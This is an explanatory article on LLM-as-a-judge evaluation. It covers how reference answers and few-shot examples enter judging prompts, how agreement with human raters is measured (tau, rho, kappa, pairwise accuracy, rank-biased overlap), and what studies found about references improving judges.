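# Reference Answers and Few-Shot Examples in LLM-Based Evaluation

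## What can an LLM judge be shown besides the answer it is judging?

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, marks answers that other models wrote. The evaluator gives this model, called the judge, a prompt containing instructions, a question and the answer to be judged, called the candidate answer or candidate. The judge returns a score, a preference or a rank. The prompt can also hold, for example, a good answer to the same question or a few earlier judgments. Researchers add such material in the hope that the judge's verdicts will come closer to those of people.

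A program can mark a multiple-choice test without a judge by comparing letters with a key, and an answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" is nearly as easy to mark. Non-factoid questions, such as "How can I concentrate better?", are harder because they call for explanation, advice or opinion and have many acceptable answers. Two good answers to that question may have no piece of advice in common. People can mark such answers, but this is slow and somewhat expensive. *LINKAGE* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) adds that the markers often need knowledge of the subject, and that even then their reading of the question and the criteria is partly subjective.

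Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU also relied on a reference, usually a human-written answer, and counted the words and word sequences it shared with the candidate. For open-ended questions, this method penalises a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference and rewards a bad one that uses similar vocabulary. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, concluded that one variant, ROUGE-L, was not selective enough to separate valid from invalid long answers to questions like "What causes traffic?". *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compared a wider set of metrics with human preferences and found that none matched those preferences nearly as often as people agreed with each other.

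*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge". They collected answers from six chatbots to 80 open-ended questions and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, say which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of first-round votes, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting.

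Results like these helped the method spread. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of the papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking their judge against people. This check matters because open questions have no answer key, so human verdicts are the only standard available, and even a perfectly consistent judge can prefer the wrong things. In the survey, judges matched people moderately well on overall quality but much less well on narrower criteria such as fluency.

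### Three formats and what they cost

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines three judging formats by what goes into the prompt. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains one answer, and the judge scores it. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. In listwise judging, the prompt contains several answers, and the judge ranks them all or decides where one of them ranks among the rest.

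The formats differ a good deal in price. Scoring *n* candidates one by one takes *n* model calls. Comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples the number of calls. A single listwise prompt can hold all the candidates, if they fit. *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) reports that ranking 15 items took 105 calls, 2,545 seconds and $0.47 with pairwise comparison, and one call, 98 seconds and $0.02 with a listwise prompt.

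LLM judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so pairwise evaluations usually run each pair in both orders and count a win only if both verdicts match. This doubles the number of judge calls. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Newer models still have this problem. On creative writing, Chen and colleagues found that swapping the order led to contradictory verdicts in 10.6% of pairs for Kimi-K2.6 and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

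Pairwise judging takes fewer LLM calls when the judge compares each candidate with a fixed text instead of with the other candidates. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to rank search results. Judging *n* candidates takes *n* calls with one fixed text and *mn* calls with *m* of them.

| Format | What one prompt holds | Calls for *n* candidates | Calls for 15 |
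|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One candidate | *n* | 15 |
| Pairwise, each pair once | Two candidates | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 105 |
| Pairwise, each pair in both orders | Two candidates | *n*(*n* − 1) | 210 |
| Pairwise against *m* fixed answers | One candidate, one fixed answer | *mn* | 60 if *m* = 4 |
| Listwise, all candidates together | All candidates | 1 | 1 |
| Listwise, one candidate among fixed answers | One candidate, several fixed answers | *n* | 15 |

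Pointwise scores can miss small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Li and colleagues note that listwise rankings are sensitive to the order of the input and can be unstable.

### Reference answers and few-shot examples

The fixed answers in the table are one kind of material an evaluator can add to the prompt. A reference answer responds to the same question as the candidate's answer and serves as a standard of comparison. A graded reference list contains several reference answers of different quality, ordered from best to worst. A few-shot example is a complete judging case with its verdict, usually about another question. The evaluator places it before the real case to demonstrate the task.

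Reference answers and few-shot examples are easy to confuse because both appear in the prompt as question-and-answer text above the candidate, and people loosely call both "examples". *LINKAGE* writes the judge's score for a candidate as *f*(*P*, *q*, *c*, *R*), where *P* is the prompt wording, *q* the question, *c* the candidate and *R* the list of references, which may be empty. The references in *R* have to change whenever *q* changes, while few-shot examples are part of *P* and can stay the same. For a test of 500 questions, somebody must therefore find or write at least 500 reference answers, but three few-shot examples may be enough for the whole test.

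Zero-shot prompting means prompting with instructions but no few-shot examples. A zero-shot prompt may still include one or more reference answers along with the candidate.

### One question in four prompts

The question about concentration, adapted from one in the *LINKAGE* prompts, shows the difference. The candidate stays the same in all four versions below, and so does the request for a score. The answers and scores are invented for illustration. The first version is bare:

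> Score the candidate answer from 0 (useless) to 10 (excellent).
>
> Question: How can I concentrate better?
>
> Candidate answer: Leave your phone in another room and work in short bursts.

Here the judge is given the question, the candidate answer and the two ends of a scale. Everything else must come from its training, including what helps people concentrate and how good an answer must be to earn a 6.

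The second version adds one reference answer:

> Score the candidate answer from 0 (useless) to 10 (excellent). Use the reference answer as a standard of comparison.
>
> Question: How can I concentrate better?
>
> Reference answer: Set a clear goal, find a quiet place and take regular breaks.
>
> Candidate answer: Leave your phone in another room and work in short bursts.

The judge now has an example of a good answer to check the candidate against. That would be nearly enough to grade an arithmetic problem, but it helps less here because the candidate gives sensible advice that the reference doesn't mention, and nothing in the prompt indicates whether it should lose points for that. ROUGE would do worse with the same two texts, because the candidate repeats only "and" from the reference's twelve words.

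In the third version a graded reference list takes the place of the single reference:

> Score the candidate answer from 0 (useless) to 10 (excellent). The reference answers run from best to worst.
>
> Question: How can I concentrate better?
>
> Reference 1: Set a clear goal, find a quiet place and take regular breaks.
>
> Reference 2: Try to focus and avoid distractions.
>
> Reference 3: Enjoy your work and concentration will come by itself.
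>
> Reference 4: Regular breaks and a quiet place are for lazy people.
>
> Candidate answer: Leave your phone in another room and work in short bursts.

What is new is the lower part of the scale. The judge has a weak answer, a poor one and a useless one to this very question, and can look for the candidate's place between them. The four levels follow the human labels in one of the datasets that Yang, Bi and colleagues used, which run from 3 for a reasonable and convincing answer down to 0 for one that makes no sense. (The last reference, incidentally, shares six of the first one's twelve words, so ROUGE would rate it far above the candidate.)

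This third prompt is still pointwise because the judge gives a score. If the judge instead ranked the candidate among the four references, from 1 (better than all of them) to 5 (worse than all of them), the prompt would be listwise, as in the LINKAGE method. Format and added material are therefore separate choices, and a fair comparison of two prompts has to keep one of them fixed.

The fourth version has no references at all, only few-shot examples:

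> Score the candidate answer from 0 (useless) to 10 (excellent).
>
> Example question: How do I get red wine out of a carpet?
>
> Example candidate answer: Blot it with a cloth, then dab on cold water and a little dish soap.
>
> Score: 9
>
> Example question: Why do cats purr?
>
> Example candidate answer: Because they are cats.
>
> Score: 1
>
> Question: How can I concentrate better?
>
> Candidate answer: Leave your phone in another room and work in short bursts.

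These examples show the judge that a single practical sentence can earn a 9, that an empty one gets a 1, and that the output should be a bare number, but they contain nothing about concentration. Whether the marks are useful depends on who gave them. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues built a few-shot prompt for GPT-4 from three examples: one where the first answer was better, one where the second was better, and one tie. The three examples made each call four times as expensive, and their verdicts all came from GPT-4 itself. Such examples can demonstrate the procedure without bringing in any human opinion.

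### Either, both or neither

A prompt can combine the third and fourth versions. *LINKAGE* tests zero-shot and few-shot prompts, both of which include the graded reference list. The difference between their results therefore reflects the few-shot examples and does not measure the value of the references.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tests prompts with and without a reference, each with and without few-shot examples, on ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Some prompts ask the judge to rate how toxic or how positive a sentence is. The shortest of these contain neither references nor examples, and the next longer ones add three scored sentences as examples. Other prompts ask whether an answer to a very hard exam question is correct, and these always include the verified answer. The shortest prompt for that task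 is therefore zero-shot with a reference, and the longest has a reference and fourteen few-shot examples.

Those fourteen examples also show why the two additions are easy to confuse, because a few-shot example can contain a reference answer. One of them asks for the multiplicative inverse of 7 modulo 29, gives 25 as the correct answer, and marks a response of 21 as false. The 25 is a reference answer for that example's question, so it doesn't help the judge decide whether a candidate answer to a different question is right.

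Judges given reference answers and few-shot examples are often given a rubric too. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, and it contains neither an answer to the question nor a verdict on another case. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) treats references, in-context examples and rubrics as three distinct ways to support a judge, and Chen and colleagues test references and rubrics both separately and together. In many prompts, however, the effects of these additions cannot be separated. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the longer prompts contain both more examples and more detailed marking instructions, so a change in the verdicts between a short prompt and a long one cannot be attributed to the examples alone.

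## How is agreement with human rankings measured?

To find out whether a reference answer or a few-shot example improves a judge, researchers run the judge with and without it and compare both sets of verdicts with human ones. They express agreement as a single number, which can be calculated in many ways. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, lists accuracy, Pearson's *r*, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and Cohen's kappa. Another is rank-biased overlap, which comes from research on search engines. The same verdicts can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

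### A worked example

Suppose a person grades five answers to one question from 0 to 3. A listwise judge ranks each answer among four reference answers, giving it a position from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The judge sees each answer in a separate prompt, so two answers can share a position.

| Answer | Human grade | Judge's position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 |
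| E | 0 | 5 |

Good answers have high grades but low rank numbers, so the correlation between the two is negative. The sign is reversed in the results below, so that 1 means perfect agreement.

Kendall's tau is based on pairs of answers. A pair is concordant if the person and the judge prefer the same answer, and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. If either of them puts the two answers level, the pair is tied and counts as neither. Five answers make ten pairs:

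| Pairs | Person | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C, A–D, A–E, B–D, B–E, C–E, D–E | Prefers the first | Prefers the first | 7 concordant |
| C–D | Prefers C | Prefers D | 1 discordant |
| A–B | Prefers A | Tie | 1 tied by the judge |
| B–C | Tie | Prefers B | 1 tied by the person |

The simplest version, tau-a, is the number of concordant pairs (*C*) minus the number of discordant pairs (*D*), divided by the number of all pairs (*N*):

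> tau-a = (*C* − *D*) / *N* = (7 − 1) / 10 = 0.60

Tied pairs add nothing above the line but still count below it. Even a judge that reproduced the human grades exactly, including the tie between B and C, would get only 0.90. Tau-b corrects for this by taking out the pairs that the person tied (*H*) and the pairs that the judge tied (*J*):

> tau-b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *H*)(*N* − *J*)) = 6 / √(9 × 9) = 0.67

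An exact copy of the human grades would now get 1.

Spearman's rho and Pearson's *r* share a formula, in which *x* and *y* are the two lists of numbers and x̄ and ȳ their averages:

> *r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

For rho, the numbers are ranks, and tied answers get the average of the ranks they share. From A to E, the person's ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 5, and the judge's are 1.5, 1.5, 4, 3 and 5. Both lists average 3. The distances from that average are −2, −0.5, −0.5, 1 and 2 for the person and −1.5, −1.5, 1, 0 and 2 for the judge. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding up gives 7.25, and the squares in each list add up to 9.5, so rho is 7.25 / 9.5 = 0.76. (Textbooks often give a shortcut based on the differences between ranks. It is exact only when there are no ties, and here it would give 0.78.)

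Pearson's *r*, calculated from the original grades and positions, is 0.81. It measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so the spacing of the scores matters as well as their order. One extreme answer can dominate the result. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) added a single distant point to noisy made-up scores and got an *r* of 0.99, compared with 0.82 for Kendall's tau.

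Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the human ranking. Without tied pairs, it is 7/8, or 0.88. If tied pairs are included and a tie counts as correct only when the judge and the humans both have it, accuracy is 7/10, or 0.70. Chen and colleagues use this stricter version as their main measure. When there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 80% is equivalent to a tau of 0.60.

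Cohen's kappa requires both sides to use the same categories. Suppose that grades 2 and 3 count as good, and so do positions 1 and 2. The person and the judge then agree on A, B and E, which makes the observed agreement *p*ₒ = 0.60. Each calls 60% of the answers good, so if they had handed out these labels at random they would still have agreed with probability *p*ₑ = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieves:

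> kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17

If position 3 counts as good too, kappa rises to 0.55, although the judge's positions have not changed.

Rank-biased overlap compares the tops of two lists. At each depth *d* it takes the share of answers that the two top-*d* lists have in common, *A*(*d*), and gives less weight to greater depths:

> RBO = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d* − 1) × *A*(*d*)

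The sum runs over all depths, and the evaluator chooses *p* between 0 and 1. A lower *p* puts more weight on the top ranks. The basic formula doesn't handle ties, so with *p* = 0.9 the score for the five answers ranges from 0.83 to 0.97, depending on how the ties are broken. These scores look high because two complete rankings of the same five answers must overlap fully by the last rank. Even a completely reversed ranking would score 0.74, whereas its tau would be −1. The measure is better suited to long lists of search results, where people read only the top.

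| Measure | Result | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.60 | How far apart two answers are |
| Tau-b | 0.67 | How far apart two answers are |
| Spearman's rho | 0.76 | The size of the gaps between neighbouring ranks |
| Pearson's *r* | 0.81 | Whether the judge is uniformly harsh or lenient |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties counted | 0.70 | How far apart two answers are |
| Pairwise accuracy, ties left out | 0.88 | The same, and every tied pair |
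| Cohen's kappa, good or bad | 0.17 or 0.55 | Differences within a category |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.9 | 0.83 to 0.97 | The size of the gaps, and to some extent the bottom of the list |

### How ties move the result

Ties are more common here than in some other kinds of data because human graders use short scales and often give several answers to a question the same grade. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024), people gave both answers the same rating in 56% of pairs on average, and GPT-4 tied about as often. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues analysed, a GPT-4 judge tied between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the languages, while two older metrics that output long decimals tied at most 1.3% of pairs.

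Papers that report "Kendall's tau" may treat these pairs differently. Between 2010 and 2022, the main annual competition for translation metrics used four different formulas under that name. On the five answers above, they give 0.56, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.67. The formula that gives 0.56 leaves out the human tie and counts the judge's tie as an error, while the one that gives 0.75 leaves out both ties. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) describes the version that leaves out human ties as tau-a, although the usual tau-a keeps them in the denominator.

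None of these formulas gives a judge credit for correctly scoring two answers as equal. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six items that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric matches the four zeros and swaps only the last two scores, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. A second metric scores the items 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets 9 pairs right but misses all 6 ties. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second, and tau-a is higher for the second, worse metric, at 0.60 versus 0.47. Pairwise accuracy with ties counted is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

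That measure also has a weakness. A judge with finely graded scores almost never produces a tie, so it gets nearly every human tie wrong. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a chosen threshold. They choose the threshold that gives the judge its best result against the human scores, which slightly inflates that result unless they choose it on separate data.

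Ties can also remove whole questions from a study. If a judge puts all the answers to a question in the same position, tau-b, rho and *r* are undefined because they require division by zero. Software usually leaves such questions out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can raise a metric's score even when the metric hasn't improved. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse bands, its average tau-b rose by a large margin, partly because difficult cases had dropped out. A judge that chooses among only five positions could benefit in the same way, so a study that reports an average tau-b should also report how many questions the average covers.

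### Averaging within questions or pooling across them

Most tests contain many questions, and there are two common ways to combine them. Researchers can calculate a correlation for each question and average the results, or they can put all the answers in one large pool and calculate a single correlation. Here is an invented test with two questions:

| Question | Answer | Human grade | Judge's score |
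|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | B | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | D | 0 | 4 |

The judge gets the order wrong on both questions, so tau is −1 for each and −1 on average. Pooling the four answers gives six pairs. The two same-question pairs are discordant, but the four that mix questions are concordant, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. All of the apparent agreement comes from comparing answers to different questions, which isn't needed to choose between two answers to the same question. Conversely, a judge that orders the answers to every question perfectly but is much stricter on some questions than others will look worse in the pool.

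Averaging within questions is usually the better way to test whether references help a judge tell good answers from bad ones, but each question's correlation is coarse when there are few answers. With three answers and no ties, for example, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The translation competition averaged within source sentences in most years, pooled everything in 2021 and did both in 2022, so its results are not directly comparable from year to year.

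### Ranking answers or ranking systems

Researchers often evaluate models to find out which of several is best. In that case, they average each model's scores and compare the judge's ranking of the models with the human ranking. This system-level agreement tends to be much higher than agreement on single answers, because averaging partly cancels out errors in opposite directions and a judge that is equally harsh on every model still ranks them correctly.

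In a 2024 study by Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, judges marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, using the accepted answers as references. *Judging the Judges* measures agreement on single answers with Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, multiplied by 100. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 66, and a simple program that searched each answer for the reference text scored 64. The best LLM judges scored in the high 80s, and people scored 96. But Mistral 7B and the text search ranked the nine models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, with rhos of 0.98 and 0.99. Some of the ranking was easy, because the nine models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo itself.

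Combining votes on the same question has a similar effect. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had been prompted to write at three levels of quality. A single vote favoured the higher level only 67% of the time, but combining all the votes on each task into a ranking of the levels gave an average rho of 0.91 with the intended order. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 60% of single verdicts were right and the combined rho was 0.42. Adding votes brings rho closer to 1 even if no judge improves, as long as the votes lean the right way and are reasonably independent. The study measured rho against the intended order rather than human grades, but combining votes would have the same effect with either.

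A rho of 0.9 for systems or combined votes is therefore not comparable to a rho of 0.5 for single answers. A judge that ranks systems well enough for a leaderboard may still be too unreliable to choose which of two answers to show a user.

### How different the candidates are

Agreement also depends on which answers are in the test. In the worked example, A is clearly the best answer and E clearly the worst, and the judge gets both more or less right. If the test had contained only B, C and D, these easy comparisons would be gone, leaving one tied pair, one concordant and one discordant. Tau-a, tau-b and rho would all be 0, even though the judge ordered those three answers exactly as before.

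This is known as restriction of range, and it affects simple agreement rates as well. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 results, GPT-4's agreement with people on untied votes ranged from 70% for pairs of models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal pairs. Test designers can choose how difficult the comparisons are. For the legal study, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare neighbouring quality levels, and it picked the intended winner in 69 and 67 of 100 cases. Other ways of producing the levels would have given agreement of up to 90%, but they chose the harder material so that the comparisons would not be trivial.

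If a collection includes a few absurd answers per question, almost any judge will score high on agreement with human rankings. A reference answer can also improve that score less, because the judge could have rejected the absurd answers without it.

### High correlation with poor agreement

A judge can rank answers exactly as people do and still give every one the wrong grade. If people grade six answers 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 and the judge gives 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, then *r* is 1, but no grades match and kappa is −0.29. This judge is ideal for picking the best answer but would be too strict for deciding whether an answer is good enough to publish.

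*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges, using both correlation and kappa. The judges and three human experts compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored them as wrong, partly right or right. The correlation test required an *r* of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 judges passed. The researchers then calculated kappa between each judge and each expert and averaged the three results. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801. A judge passed if its average was no more than one standard deviation below the human average, and 27 did. Of these, 23 were within the human range, and 4 agreed with the experts more than the experts usually agreed with each other.

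The nine judges that passed only the correlation test included GPT-4o, with an *r* of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73, and GPT-5 Chat, with 0.81 and 0.72. Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough. The formulas support this, but the data are weaker evidence for it than the drop from 36 judges to 27 suggests. The nine that failed had the lowest correlations of the 36, so an *r* threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges without a kappa test. The kappa test also gave different results for judges with nearly equal kappas. Qwen2.5-32B passed with 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754, apparently because the human baseline shifted slightly from judge to judge.

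Percent agreement is less revealing than kappa. In the trivia study, some judges agreed with people on over 90% of answers and still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. Thakur and colleagues chose Scott's pi over kappa because kappa penalizes a lenient judge less. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label rates, which partly adjusts for a judge's tendency to say "good" too often. Pi uses the average of the two raters' rates for both. In the worked example with position 3 counted as good, the judge calls four answers good and the person calls three good, so pi is 0.52 and kappa is 0.55. When both raters have the same label rates, the two measures are equal.

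### What people's disagreement means for the judge's score

People disagree about open questions, so matching them 80% of the time may be a very good result for a judge or a rather poor one. To put the figure in context, papers usually report how often people agree with each other. The two figures are often calculated differently, however, and then they can't be properly compared.

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters, one of each type, give the same vote on a randomly chosen question. They point out that this measure can make a judge seem better than people. Suppose three people vote for answers A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes for A, exactly as two of the people did, has an agreement of 2/3, twice the human figure.

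They therefore added a comparison with the human majority, counting half a match where the people were evenly split. With the majority added, the first-round results for GPT-4 in 2023 look like this:

| Who is compared | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and the human majority | 85% | 67% |
| One person and the human majority | 90% | 81% |

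GPT-4 agrees with a single person slightly more often than another person does. It agrees with the majority less often than a person does, by 5 points without ties and 14 with them. The majority comparison somewhat favors people, because the definition does not take a person's own vote out of the majority. The highest possible agreement with a single person is 90%, which a judge would reach by always voting with the majority, while 81% is the rate at which another person would agree.

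Later papers sometimes confuse these figures. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues for the claim that GPT-4 agrees with the human consensus more than individual people do, and concludes that good judges are at or above the human ceiling. The table shows the reverse. The claim refers to Chatbot Arena, the study's other dataset, for which the researchers did not measure agreement between people.

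The same mismatch occurs with correlations, because the average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored answers to questions about culture. The judges seemed to beat the human level for overall quality when they were compared with the average of three people. When they were compared with one person at a time, as the people were, their correlation was 0.42, below the 0.47 between people. On two more subjective criteria, the judges' correlations were only 58% and 66% of the human figure.

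He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, propose a fairer human baseline. They compare each rater with the median of the other raters, and the judge with the median of all the raters. They applied this to three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. The best judges from the original studies (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large) all scored below the human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

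He and colleagues also looked separately at the items that people disagreed about most. Judges often seem to outperform humans on these items, but choosing items because certain raters disagreed on them guarantees low agreement among those raters, and not between them and an outsider. To test this effect, the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place and selected the disputed items using only the other raters. For the content of code summaries, the human outsider showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo.

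*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares how often its judge agreed with people to how often people agreed with each other. Six people checked whether chatbot responses broke a given rule, with two people on each response. The judge agreed with a single person 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Both results are for pairs of individual raters on the same 90 responses, so the comparison is fair, though the sample is small.

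Even a fair baseline applies only to the people who took part. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. They seem to have been rating something else, since their scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

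High agreement within a group therefore doesn't show that a judge could or should reach the same level. Seeing each other's scores before a second round of rating also helped the experts agree, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. Narayanan tested one dataset and one family of models, and could not determine which group was right or whether the difference came from the people or the procedure.

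## Does a reference answer raise agreement, and what if it is wrong?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried reference answers because GPT-4 was making mistakes when it judged simple mathematics. In one case, it compared two chatbots' answers for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One chatbot answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 wrote out the subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and ruled that the second chatbot was right. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when it answered the question by itself.

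They compared three prompts on ten mathematics questions. Each question came with one answer from LLaMA-13B and one from Vicuna-13B, and GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, giving 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Compare the two answers | 14 of 20 |
| Chain-of-thought | Solve the problem step by step, then compare | 6 of 20 |
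| Reference-guided | Compare both answers with a reference | 3 of 20 |

With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 saw the candidates' answers while solving the problem and often copied their mistakes. For the reference-guided prompt, GPT-4 first solved each problem in a separate call without seeing those answers, and the researchers then added its solution to the judging prompt. This reference contained no outside knowledge, so it probably helped because GPT-4 wrote it before seeing any wrong answers.

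This method is limited because a judge that gets a question wrong on its own will write a wrong reference. The test was also very small. A drop from 14 failures to 3 is unlikely to be chance, but a drop from 6 to 3 easily could be.

### Expert references for finance questions

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test and compared the judges with human experts. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. They aimed for questions with a single, unambiguous answer. One question was how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a company's accounts for the first year. The answer is that it adds an expense of $7,875, of which the company has not yet paid $4,875.

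Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues had built. MT-Bench includes reference answers by GPT-4 for these questions, and its standard procedure shows them to the judge. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found 15 of them faulty. Some had the wrong final answer, and others reached the right one through invalid reasoning. One reference gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 rather than 3, because GPT-4 dropped a minus sign in one step. The researchers corrected the references by hand before using them.

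Six models each answered the 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, with instructions to be strict and to fail a response if any part was wrong. All three gave the same definite verdict on 54% of the responses. The researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear majority verdict, leaving 1,036 responses for pointwise judging. They also formed 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

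Five of the six models then served as judges, all of them released in 2024. Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with the human-written one. Its verdict was the majority of five runs, and it saw each pair in both orders. Pointwise agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, came out as follows:

| Judge | No reference | Self-generated reference | Human reference |
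|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The human reference raised every judge's agreement with the experts by 0.21 to 0.45. The small Qwen model with the reference agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without it. The gains were similar when the researchers repeated the test with a differently worded prompt. Every judge with a human reference also beat the best reward model on the pairs. Reward models are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and the best one reached a kappa of 0.44. ROUGE, using the same human references, reached 0.26.

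### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

Because the judges had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions that each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. These are the results for pairs:

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Self-generated reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
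| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The human reference raised agreement by 0.14 on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and by 0.53 on questions it had got wrong. GPT-4o's self-generated reference improved its judging of the first group, as in the 2023 test, but worsened its judging of the second. No judge in the table gained from its own reference on questions it had got wrong.

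The size of that second group depends on the judge and the subject. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so about a third of the questions were in the group. For Yi, which answered 36% correctly, it was nearly two-thirds. An evaluator who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell which questions the judge would get wrong.

Pointwise judging showed the same pattern, with one odd result. With the human reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.81 on questions it had answered incorrectly and 0.59 on those it had answered correctly. Kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, which differs between the two groups, so the gap does not mean that GPT-4o judged the harder questions better. Its F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.84 and 0.86.

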